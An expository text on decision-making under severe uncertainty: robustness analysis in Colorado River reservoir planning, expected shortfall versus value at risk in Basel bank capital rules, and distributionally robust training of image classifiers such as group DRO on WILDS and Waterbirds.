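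For each statistic and each alternative, the algorithm finds a cut-off that makes about 90% of the futures on the safe side successes. The planners then choose the statistic that predicts failure most accurately on average across the alternatives.

Suppose there are only 15 futures, and in ten of them the driest decade averages at least 12 maf a year. Nine of those ten succeed, and four of the other five fail. A cut-off of 12 maf then predicts success with 90% accuracy and failure with 80% accuracy. The method keeps only the first figure near 90%, so readers also need the second to know how reliably a dry decade leads to failure.

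The Bureau of Reclamation found that under the Supply Driven rules, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river has a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The planners conclude that these rules will probably let the lake drop too low unless the future is wetter than the recent past. A water user can check that conclusion against the record without accepting any forecast for 2050.

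### How the alternatives performed in a very dry decade

For its summary of the final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation sorted the futures by the river's average flow from 2027 to 2036. The driest category contains futures below 10 million acre-feet a year, at least 15% drier than the worst decade on record. The table gives results from the Bureau's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) as shares of months, unlike robustness scores, which count whole futures.

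| Alternative | Largest planned yearly cut downstream of Lake Powell | Months with Lake Powell above 3,500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 maf | under 50% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 maf | 20% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 maf | 35% |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 maf | 62% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 maf | 72% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 maf | 87% |

The cuts include assumptions about reduced deliveries to Mexico. The cuts mainly protect Lake Mead, while Lake Powell depends more directly on how much water its operators release, so a higher figure in one column doesn't always come with a higher figure in the other. Maximum Operational Flexibility does best at Lake Powell partly because it limits releases to the lake's inflow once the lake falls to 3,510 feet.

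The alternatives rank differently at Lake Mead. The modelled version of the Preferred Alternative keeps the lake at or above 975 feet in 51% of months, compared with 44% for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 41% for Enhanced Coordination. These are the three most protective alternatives, and they still leave the lake too low in about half of months or more.

No Action imposes the smallest planned cuts, but in such a drought Lake Mead often approaches dead pool, where the dam physically can't deliver the water and users face large unplanned cuts.

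### Decision rules for a table without probabilities

The results don't identify a single best option for a planner. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and a small example shows how much the resulting choices can differ. Options A, B and C yield different benefits in wet, middling and dry futures.

| Option | Wet | Middling | Dry | Average | Worst | Largest regret | Futures with at least 5 | Futures with at least 6 |
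|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 0 | **6.0** | 0 | 5 | 2 of 3 | **2 of 3** |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 3 | **4** | 2 of 3 | **2 of 3** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | **5** | 7 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 |

A has the best equal-weight average. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, selects the alternative with the best worst-case result, which is C. Machine-learning researchers use the same principle when they train a classifier to perform as well as possible on the group for which it performs worst. In a study with 1,200 futures, the maximin choice could depend entirely on a single extreme trace, and if every alternative failed completely in that trace, they would all tie.

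B is the minimax regret choice. In the wet future, A has the best yield, 12, so the regret is 4 for B and 7 for C. In the dry future, C is best, and the regret is 5 for A and 2 for B. B's largest regret is therefore 4, compared with 5 for A and 7 for C.

A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others it picks. If we add an option D that yields 0, 0 and 11, its dry yield raises B's largest regret to 8, while C's stays at 7. The rule then switches from B to C, even though D's own largest regret is 12.

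Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a result that is good enough. The Bureau's robustness score is a satisficing rule because it counts the futures in which an alternative reaches a threshold. Adding another alternative to the list doesn't change the existing scores, but they depend heavily on the threshold. For example, C succeeds in every future and comes first with a threshold of 5, but succeeds in none and comes last with a threshold of 6.

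The Bureau has physical reasons for its thresholds at the dams. Thresholds for fish, recreation or acceptable water cuts need more judgment, and the planners held three to six meetings for each resource with the experts who helped set these thresholds.

### Robust decision making and info-gap theory

The Bureau's approach draws heavily on robust decision making, a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes at RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts begin with some candidate plans and a computer model rather than an agreed forecast. They test the plans in many possible futures, often compare the plans by regret (how far each falls short of the best plan for a given future), and search for the conditions in which the most promising plan does badly. They then change the plan or add a safeguard, test it again, and show decision-makers what each improvement costs.

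The Bureau opened part of its search for better plans to the public through a website where people could design operating rules for the Colorado and test them in thousands of simulated futures. Users entered more than 500 strategies, and the Bureau drew on them when it wrote the alternatives.

Info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim presents in *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2001), starts from a single best estimate. It asks how wrong that estimate can be before a plan stops giving an acceptable result. Let $U(\alpha)$ be the set of conditions within a distance $\alpha$ of the estimate, $r(d,u)$ the result of plan $d$ under condition $u$, and $r_c$ the lowest acceptable result. The robustness of the plan is

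$$\hat\alpha(d) = \max\left\{\alpha : \min_{u \in U(\alpha)} r(d,u) \ge r_c\right\}.$$

The classifier measure that Detavernier and De Bock tested follows the same idea.

In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objected that this search covers only the neighbourhood of one estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, as it may be under severe uncertainty, its neighbourhood is the wrong place to look. He also argued that the method is a form of maximin, since it takes the worst result within each distance of the estimate.

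An invented example illustrates the first objection. A thrifty set of rules works for average flows from 11 to 14 million acre-feet (maf), but not above that, because its full reservoirs spill in wetter years. A generous set works from 12 to 20 maf. If the estimate is 12.4 maf, the thrifty rules can tolerate an error of 1.4 maf and the generous ones only 0.4, so info-gap analysis ranks the thrifty rules higher. If the estimate is 16 maf, the generous rules can tolerate an error of 4 maf, while the thrifty ones fail even if the estimate is exactly right. Between 8 and 20 maf, the generous rules work over a range of 8 maf and the thrifty ones over 3.

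Ben-Haim and his supporters reply that the method never assumes the estimate is accurate. It puts no upper limit on $\alpha$, and it helps planners who can't name the worst case that ordinary maximin requires. This answers the objection that info-gap analysts must know the size of their error, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that the method searches locally. The search stops at the first failure, so results further away, good or bad, don't affect the score.

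Repeating the analysis from several starting estimates reduces the problem and makes the method more like robust decision making. Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both methods to the problem of cutting greenhouse gas emissions in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), and the two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

### Whether the tests were severe enough

The argument that the Bureau should have studied larger cuts relies mainly on the Bureau's own results. The Preferred Alternative allows yearly cuts of up to 3.0 maf for the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada, or 40% of their normal 7.5 maf. The four Upper Basin states contribute at most 0.2 maf a year, and only voluntarily.

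The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that in critically dry futures even unprecedented reductions may not stabilise the reservoirs. A critic can fairly answer that the study should have kept testing cuts, including compulsory ones upstream, until it found enough to stabilise them. Such an alternative might have been politically or legally impossible, but it would have shown how large the problem is.

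The record since 2007 partly supports this criticism. The planners judge that the 2007 rules were not robust enough, because the reservoirs stayed low despite almost continuous emergency measures. By August 2026 both lakes had reached record lows, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

The complaint is weaker when it concerns the range of river flows. Average flow over the whole simulation ranges from about 8 to 20 maf a year across the traces. For droughts lasting two to twenty years, at least half of the traces contain one worse than any on record. The driest decade in the final summary averages about 6.8 maf a year, 42% below the worst decade on record. Critics have a better argument about the proportion of dry traces. Only about a tenth average less than 11 maf a year over the whole simulation,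 so a rule that fails only in those traces can still score about 90%.

### How the choice of futures brings back likelihood

A robustness score gives every future the same weight, so the people who choose the futures also decide how much each kind counts, much as if they had assigned it a probability. Suppose one set of rules succeeds in 90% of futures that resemble recent history and in 30% of futures with a strong drying trend, while a second set succeeds in 70% of the first kind and 60% of the second. If each kind makes up half of the sample, the second set of rules scores higher, 65% to 60%. If futures that resemble recent history make up three quarters of the sample, the first set scores higher, 75% to 67.5%.

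The Bureau of Reclamation took its 400 traces from five sources:

- 36 that reuse the flows of 1988 to 2023
- 64 from climate models
- 100 that combine a drying trend with larger swings between years
- 50 that reshuffle the flows of a severe sixteenth-century drought
- 150 that combine an older generation of climate models with wet and dry sequences from the distant past

An algorithm picked the last two groups to be as different as possible from the traces already chosen and from one another. This fills gaps in the range but gives unusual futures more weight than a random draw would.

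The planners also judged plausibility more directly. Before sampling the last group, they removed 996 of its 5,600 traces as too wet, because they doubted the high flows and did not want to shift the whole sample. They kept all 64 traces from the newer climate models, including some of the wettest in the final set. They also used the drying trend as the reference for every vulnerability chart, to help readers judge how likely bad outcomes would be if the present decline continued. These choices are defensible, but they are judgments about which futures deserve attention.

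The Bureau's main answer is that the scores are only meant for comparing alternatives. That works when one alternative succeeds in every future where another does, because no weighting of the futures can reverse their order, but not when each succeeds in futures where the other fails, or when one protects the lakes and the other protects deliveries.

The vulnerability analysis is a stronger answer, which the Bureau of Reclamation says doesn't need any single set of flows to be correct. Its 90% cut-off can still move when the mix of traces changes, though probably less than the robustness score does. If the driest decade alone decided whether the rules failed, the cut-off would stay the same however often dry decades appeared in the sample, but other features of the flow also matter.

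Users of robust decision making also work backwards from the choice to the probability it would require. In the table of three options, let $p$ be the probability of the dry future, and let the wet and middling futures share the rest equally. The expected yields are

$$A: 9(1-p), \qquad B: 7-4p, \qquad C: 5.$$

A is best when $p$ is below 0.4, B between 0.4 and 0.5, and C above 0.5. Someone who can't defend an exact probability may still be confident that drought is more likely than not, which is enough to choose C. The decision still depends on likelihood, but people consider it last, as a narrow question they can debate openly.

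### The decision and the lawsuit

The Interior Department adopted the ten-year framework on 21 August 2026, together with the first detailed rules, which cover 2027 and 2028. It had originally planned rules lasting about 20 years, but the seven states could not agree on any. The Bureau used judgment rather than a formula, and preferred the framework because it thought the balance between reservoir levels and water cuts was reasonable. The modelled version used a stand-in for the detailed rules, most of which have not been written yet.

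Reviewing the rules every two years reduces the need to foresee the whole decade. If Lake Powell seems likely to fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, officials will consult on further action. This lets them respond to a drought outside the tested range, but water users can't know in advance what the response will be.

The first rules are meant to keep Lake Powell at or above 3,510 feet and cut the Lower Basin's use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). Arizona loses 27.1% of its normal share, Nevada 16.7% and California 10%. The three states must also conserve and store at least another 0.7 million acre-feet.

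Nevada sued on 24 August, alleging among other things that the government failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives or to assess the effects of the cuts correctly. In October, Arizona asked to join the case (KJZZ, *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada*, 2026). Both states want a new plan that spreads the cuts more evenly across the basin, so their main complaint is that the cuts are too harsh on them. They have not asked for an immediate pause, and KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reported in November that legal experts expected the case to take a while.

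## How banks measure their worst losses

The robustness score for the Colorado counted the futures in which a set of rules failed, but did not measure how badly the rules failed. Until the losses of 2007 and 2008, banks' measures of trading risk similarly left out how large the worst losses could be. Unlike the river planners, a bank sees new prices every day for most of what it trades, so it can estimate probabilities from past data. Regulators use these estimates to decide how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

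The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards. These bind banks only after members write them into their own rules. For trading losses, the Committee has replaced value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level.

### Two bonds and two measures

Let $L$ be the loss over a fixed period. Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

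$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of €10 million should expect to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. The figure does not depend on how much more. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss within the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

Suppose two independent bonds each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 96% chance of avoiding a loss, so its 95% VaR is 0. The chance that both avoid a loss is only 92.16%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100, even though the VaRs of the separate bonds add up to 0.

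For ES, the worst 5% of outcomes for one bond consists of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it loses nothing. The average is 80. For the pair, both bonds default in 0.16% of cases, and the remaining 4.84% of the tail loses 100:

$$\frac{0.16 \times 200 + 4.84 \times 100}{5} = 103.2.$$

That is well below 160, the sum of the two bonds' separate ES figures, so diversification lowers ES. The two measures would lead an investor with 200 to divide between the bonds to opposite choices.

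| Amounts in the two bonds | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 0 | 0 | 160 |
| 150 and 50 | 50 | 131.6 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 103.2 |

VaR can also fall when large losses become more likely. If the bonds always defaulted together instead of independently, the pair would lose 200 with a probability of 4%. Its VaR would fall from 100 to 0, while its ES would rise to 160.

### Coherent measures of risk

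Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions for a sensible measure:

- If one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every circumstance, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a sum of cash to a portfolio lowers its risk by that sum.
- Doubling every holding doubles the risk.
- The risk of two portfolios together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

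VaR breaks the last condition in the bond example, because 100 is more than 0 plus 0. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that ES meets all four. It meets the last one because the pair's worst 5% of outcomes may not be the worst 5% for each bond, so each bond's average loss in those outcomes is at most its own ES.

VaR also meets the last condition at the high confidence levels banks use if returns follow a normal distribution, but returns on bonds that rarely default and lose a lot when they do are very far from normal. The doubling condition is debatable, since a position twice as large may be more than twice as hard to sell.

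### Minimising expected shortfall

To calculate ES from its definition, one first has to find the VaR, which changes with every change in the portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed this obstacle with the formula

$$\text{ES}_\alpha(L) = \min_c\left\{c + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E[\max(L-c,\,0)]\right\}.$$

One can think of $c$ as money set aside in advance. At a level of 95%, each unit of loss beyond $c$ counts 20 times. For the pair of bonds, the expected loss is 8, so setting aside nothing gives 20 × 8 = 160. Setting aside 100 leaves a 0.16% chance of losing another 100, which gives 100 + 20 × 0.16 = 103.2. Setting aside 200 gives 200. The lowest value, 103.2, is the ES, and the $c$ that produces it, 100, is the VaR.

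A computer can therefore search for the best portfolio and the best $c$ at the same time. If the losses come from a list of scenarios and grow in proportion to the holdings, this search is a linear programme, which standard software can solve for thousands of scenarios. ES also equals the highest average loss that a limited reweighting of the data can produce, and this property is useful for training image classifiers.

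### The change in the Basel rules

Under the old 99% standard, a loss with a probability below 1% had no effect on VaR. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) describes the result as a perverse incentive to hold positions that carried little risk in normal conditions but a great deal in extreme ones. For example, a contract that loses 1,000 with a probability of 0.5%, and otherwise nothing, has a 99% VaR of 0. The VaR would still be 0 if the possible loss were a million. The contract's 97.5% ES is 200 and rises in proportion to the possible loss.

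The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) first proposed switching to ES. In a second consultation under the same title, the Basel Committee (2013) chose the 97.5% level because it would capture a broadly similar amount of risk to 99% VaR, with generally more stable results. For a normal distribution, the two are almost identical, with ES at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. They differ more when extreme losses are common. For example, ES is about 11% higher for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is often used to model volatile markets.

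Changing the measure alone would therefore have added little capital for many ordinary portfolios. The Committee also found that banks had based their figures on recent, calm markets, which left them with too little capital when the crisis began. Banks had assumed that they could sell or hedge any position within ten days, and that gains in one market would partly offset losses in another, as in the past. In the crisis, they could not find buyers, and diversification no longer reduced their losses.

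The Basel Committee's January 2016 standard also addresses these assumptions. Banks must calculate ES for a period of severe stress and allow up to 120 days to exit the least liquid positions. The rules also limit the credit for diversification across broad classes of risk, such as shares and interest rates, by averaging the joint ES with the sum of the separate ones. If the two bonds stood for two such classes, the result would be halfway between 103.2 and 160. The Committee revised the standard in 2019 and estimated that it would raise capital for market risk by 22% on average (*The market risk framework in brief*, 2019).

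### Adoption by late 2026

The Basel Committee wanted the rules in force by 1 January 2023. In October 2025 it reported that they had taken effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions, compared with about 80% for its revised credit-risk rules.

The European Union adopted the rest of the package in 2025 but postponed the market-risk part for two years, partly because other major jurisdictions were late. According to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*, the Commission planned to start on 1 January 2027 with three years of temporary changes, including a multiplier to offset increases in capital. The European Banking Authority (2026) noted that the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the plan in August. In December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*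 that the Commission was still working on permanent reforms.

The Bank of England issued its final Basel rules in January 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*), and the market risk rules are expected to start in January 2028, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 without a deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*), and the rules were still pending in November (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

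Even where the rules apply, a bank calculates its own ES only for trading desks on which it uses an internal model. For the others, it uses a standardised calculation with weights that regulators set. Risk managers expect few desks to use models even after the latest reforms (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). The June relief did little to encourage European banks to use internal models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). ES may therefore matter more as the basis for the Committee's thinking than as a number banks calculate daily.

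### Estimating a tail from six bad days

A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is about six days. If the losses on those days are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 30, the average is 15. If the largest loss were 60 instead of 30, the average would be 20. A single day can therefore raise the estimate by a third without changing the cut-off where the tail begins.

Six observations may also contain less information than they seem to. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to start from losses over ten days and lets them use overlapping periods. A one-day crash then falls into ten successive periods, so all six of the worst losses may include it. Banks can instead simulate thousands of losses from a fitted distribution, but how large the extremes are depends on the shape the bank assumed for the tail. A longer record helps only if markets behaved similarly in the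 earlier years.

### Checking the forecasts

Supervisors backtest a model by comparing its past forecasts with the bank's actual gains and losses. This is simple for VaR, because they can count the days, called exceptions, on which the loss exceeded the forecast. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still uses this count, even though it sets capital using ES. If a bank has up to four exceptions to the 99% VaR in 250 days, its capital multiplier stays at 1.5. The multiplier rises in steps to 1.92 for nine exceptions. At ten or more, it becomes 2 or the bank may lose permission to use the model.

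The count is a weak test. If days are independent, an accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. A model whose forecast is exceeded twice as often as it should be still has four or fewer in about 44% of years. The count also treats a loss just above the forecast the same as one ten times as large, the weakness that led the Basel Committee to replace VaR. It covers one-day losses in current markets, not losses over weeks of severe stress. The Committee defends the one-day period by arguing that large banks change their portfolios too much over longer ones.

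Testing ES directly is harder. Forecasters can compare VaR estimates using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, gives the true value the best average score. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a rule exists. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that ES cannot be backtested in this way because it is not elicitable.

One of the two bonds can help explain why. It has a 95% ES of 80, and so does a contract that always loses exactly 80. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two to hold. The worst 5% of outcomes then consists of a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 3% chance of losing 80, so the ES is 88. If a scoring rule gave its best average result to a forecast of 80 for both the bond and the contract, it would also favour 80 for the coin toss, because the average score there is the mean of the other two. The correct forecast is 88, so no scoring rule for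 ES alone can favour the correct forecast in all three cases.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, get round the problem by scoring forecasts of VaR and ES as a pair. Once the VaR fixes where the tail begins, the ES is an ordinary average of the losses beyond it, and averages are easy to score. A supervisor can then test whether a bank's forecasts score better than a standard model's by more than chance would explain. However, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that this method compares only pairs. If one bank has the better VaR forecast and another the better ES forecast, the joint score does not rank their ES forecasts separately.

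*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes counting exceptions at several VaR levels at once. Since ES is an average of VaRs across the tail, a model that passes at several levels probably has a reasonable ES too. The elicitability objection applies only to comparing models, so a supervisor can still test whether one model's ES forecasts are plausible, but any such test is weak because there are few observations in the tail.

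### Crises that are missing from the data

Better scoring can't help if the next crisis differs from every earlier one. The Basel rules reduce the problem by making banks look for the worst twelve months for their current portfolio in a record that reaches back at least to 2007. Many of today's prices did not exist then, so banks start with a smaller set of prices and rates that do have a long history and scale up the result:

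$$\text{ES} = \text{ES}_{R,S} \times \frac{\text{ES}_{F,C}}{\text{ES}_{R,C}}.$$

Here $R$ is the reduced set, $F$ the full set, $S$ the stress period and $C$ the current year. The ratio may not fall below 1. If the reduced set gives an ES of 90 under stress and 32 now, and the full set gives 40 now, the capital figure is 90 × 40/32 = 112.5. The method assumes that the risks missing from the reduced set grow in a crisis about as much as the others. A new product whose price is steady today but collapses in the next crisis would break that assumption.

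When a price has too few real observations, the rules replace the model with a stress test, which starts from a damaging event and calculates the loss. If a bank cannot produce a scenario its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. Stress tests can include events that have never happened, but somebody has to think of them, just as the Colorado planners had to think of possible futures. Supervisors also run stress tests on whole banks. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes to make its test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Transparency lets outsiders find errors in the test, but it may also help banks choose risks that the test misses.

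### Limits that do not depend on a probability

A cap on exposure limits how much a bank can lose to one borrower or on one position, however likely the loss is. Suppose a bank with 1,000 of capital wants to lend 900 to a single company, and its model puts the chance of default at 0.1%. If the bank would lose the whole loan in a default, the 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) is 0.001 × 900/0.025 = 36, or only 3.6% of capital. But if the company defaults, the bank loses 90% of its capital. A cap of 250 would limit that loss to 25%, even if the model had underestimated the chance of default.

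A limit on ES would not give the same protection as the cap, even if the model were right. A loss of 1,000 with a probability of 0.1% has an ES of 40, and so does a loss of 10,000 with a probability of 0.01%. The possible loss can keep growing as its probability shrinks, so keeping ES below 40 doesn't limit how much the bank could lose. The cap does, because a loss can't exceed the exposure.

The Basel Committee's separate large exposures framework generally limits a bank's exposure to one borrower or connected group to 25% of its core capital. In 2025 the Committee judged the UK's version largely compliant, the second-highest grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2013 the Committee also considered checking each trading desk's capital against a measure of the desk's size that didn't depend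 on a model. A desk with too little capital for its size would have lost permission to use its model or had to hold more capital. The 2019 explanatory note lists only two tests for desks and doesn't include this check.

Caps have drawbacks too. They block safe loans along with dangerous ones, and loans below the limit can still go to good or bad borrowers, so a bank still needs a risk measure for those loans. Some contracts also have no fixed maximum loss. If a bank promises to deliver at today's price a share it does not own, it loses more the higher the share price rises, so the regulator must decide what counts as the exposure before capping it. A cap on each borrower also does not prevent a common-cause failure. A bank with 1,000 of capital that lends 250 to each of four property developers can still lose all of its capital in one property crash.

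## Training image classifiers for places they have not seen

An image classifier can fail when it is used in a new place. Suppose researchers train a program to find tumours on slides from three hospitals, then use it at a fourth that stains its tissue a deeper purple. The disease is the same, but the program may make mistakes if it has learned to rely on the shade of the stain.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets in which changes like this occur naturally. One, Camelyon17, consists of about 450,000 small patches from lymph-node slides at five Dutch hospitals. The classifier must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. The researchers trained it on slides from three hospitals, chose its settings on a fourth, and tested it on the fifth, whose slides looked the most distinctive. Another, iWildCam, holds about 203,000 photographs from camera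 traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The classifier must name the species, or report an empty frame, in photographs from 48 sites not used in training.

| Data set | Measure | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

Half of the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's identifications of that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so an animal with ten photographs counts as much as the empty frames, which make up about a third of the pictures. Accuracy on iWildCam falls by only 4 points at new sites while macro F1 falls by 16, which suggests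 that performance drops most on rare species.

Unfamiliarity explains much of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital, though its slides may also be harder to read. When the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results also varied widely between ten training runs that differed only in their random choices, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the ordinary training and reports 96.6% accuracy in the familiar hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% in the other two.

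### Average loss and worst-case loss

Developers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They choose the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Training the model to minimize its average loss assumes that the cases it will be used on come from the same distribution as the training data. It also lets the model do badly on a rare kind of case if that helps on a common one.

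Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single distribution with a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions the model might meet, and minimises the worst expected loss over that set:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal Q} \; E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x,y)\big].$$

This is the maximin rule, applied to distributions instead of river flows. If $\mathcal Q$ contains only the training distribution, the method is the same as ERM. If it contains every conceivable distribution, no classifier can do well on all of them. The result therefore depends on which distributions developers include in $\mathcal Q$.

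### Drawing the set of distributions

When developers know which groups matter, they can let $\mathcal Q$ contain every mixture of those groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst-case loss over $\mathcal Q$ is therefore the loss on the worst group.

Without group labels, developers can limit how much the new distribution may favour any example. Suppose no example may become more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as probable as in training. The worst distribution gives the highest losses as much weight as the limit allows, so

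$$\sup_{Q:\; dQ/dP \,\le\, 1/(1-\alpha)} E_Q[\ell] = \text{ES}_\alpha(\ell).$$

The right-hand side is expected shortfall, the measure used in the Basel rules. For example, suppose eight of ten photographs have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3, so the average is 0.48. If the limit is 5, so that $\alpha$ is 0.8, a photograph's weight can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The worst distribution puts half its weight on each of the two photographs with the highest losses. This gives an average loss of 2, which is also the average over the worst fifth of the photographs.

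This protects groups that nobody has labelled. Any group that makes up at least a fifth of the photographs has an average loss of at most 2, because a world containing only that group would raise the weight of each of its photographs at most fivefold. But the examples with the highest losses may be mislabelled. In iWildCam, some ecologists gave every picture in a burst the same species label, including frames taken after the animal had left, and robust training would put extra weight on fitting such mistakes.

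Both sets only change the weights of existing images. A Wasserstein ball can also include images that nobody has taken. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance one has to move the probability to turn one into the other, and the ball contains every distribution within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) gives a simple formula for a cost that changes linearly with an uncertain price:

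$$\sup_{Q:\;W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon} E_Q[J] = E_{\hat P}[J] + \varepsilon\,|a|.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the observed distribution and $a$ is the change in cost per unit of price. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier whose loss depends linearly on the shade of a stain. Suppose one classifier has an average loss of 0.10 and a slope of 0.4, and another has an average loss of 0.15 and a slope of 0.1. The first has the lower worst-case loss when the radius is below about 0.17, and the second does when the radius is larger. The second classifier is more robust because, as with the tile factory's clay, it responds less to a noise factor.

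### Group DRO and the birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to train large networks on the worst group. Their algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group and updates it during training:

1. Label every training example with its group and give all groups equal weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and calculate the loss $\ell$.
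3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With two groups, a step size of 0.1 and a loss of 2, the weight of the chosen group rises from 50% to about 55%. Groups the network handles badly keep gaining influence until their losses fall. The procedure adds less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges for convex losses. Neural network losses are not convex, so for those they rely on experiments.

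For one experiment, researchers built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The researchers compared methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier performs worst.

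With standard settings, group DRO helped less than expected. Networks of this size can memorise every training image, and once they do, the loss is close to zero even on the worst group, which leaves little for group DRO to reduce. Ordinary training scored 60.0% on the worst group of new images, and group DRO scored 76.9%. On a second data set, where the task was to recognise celebrities' hair colour, both scored 41.1%.

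The researchers then prevented memorisation by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large parameters. On Waterbirds with early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% for group DRO but only 6.7% for ordinary training. When a network can't fit all the training examples, minimising the average loss leads it to fit the smallest group worst. The table shows the Waterbirds results after a wider search for each method's best settings.

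| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of all groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Sampling the groups equally is much simpler than group DRO and achieves most of the improvement on Waterbirds. But on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

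All of this required labels for the background as well as the bird. A density-ratio limit would not need background labels, but the limit would have to be about 86 to cover 56 images out of 4,795. Training would then concentrate on the 56 images with the highest losses, whatever the cause.

### The price in average accuracy

Consider a classifier that serves two groups, one with 95% of the cases and the other with 5%.

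| Training | Common group | Rare group | Average at 95% and 5% | Average at 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 40% | 94.2% | 68.5% |
| Robust | 93% | 85% | 92.6% | 89.0% |

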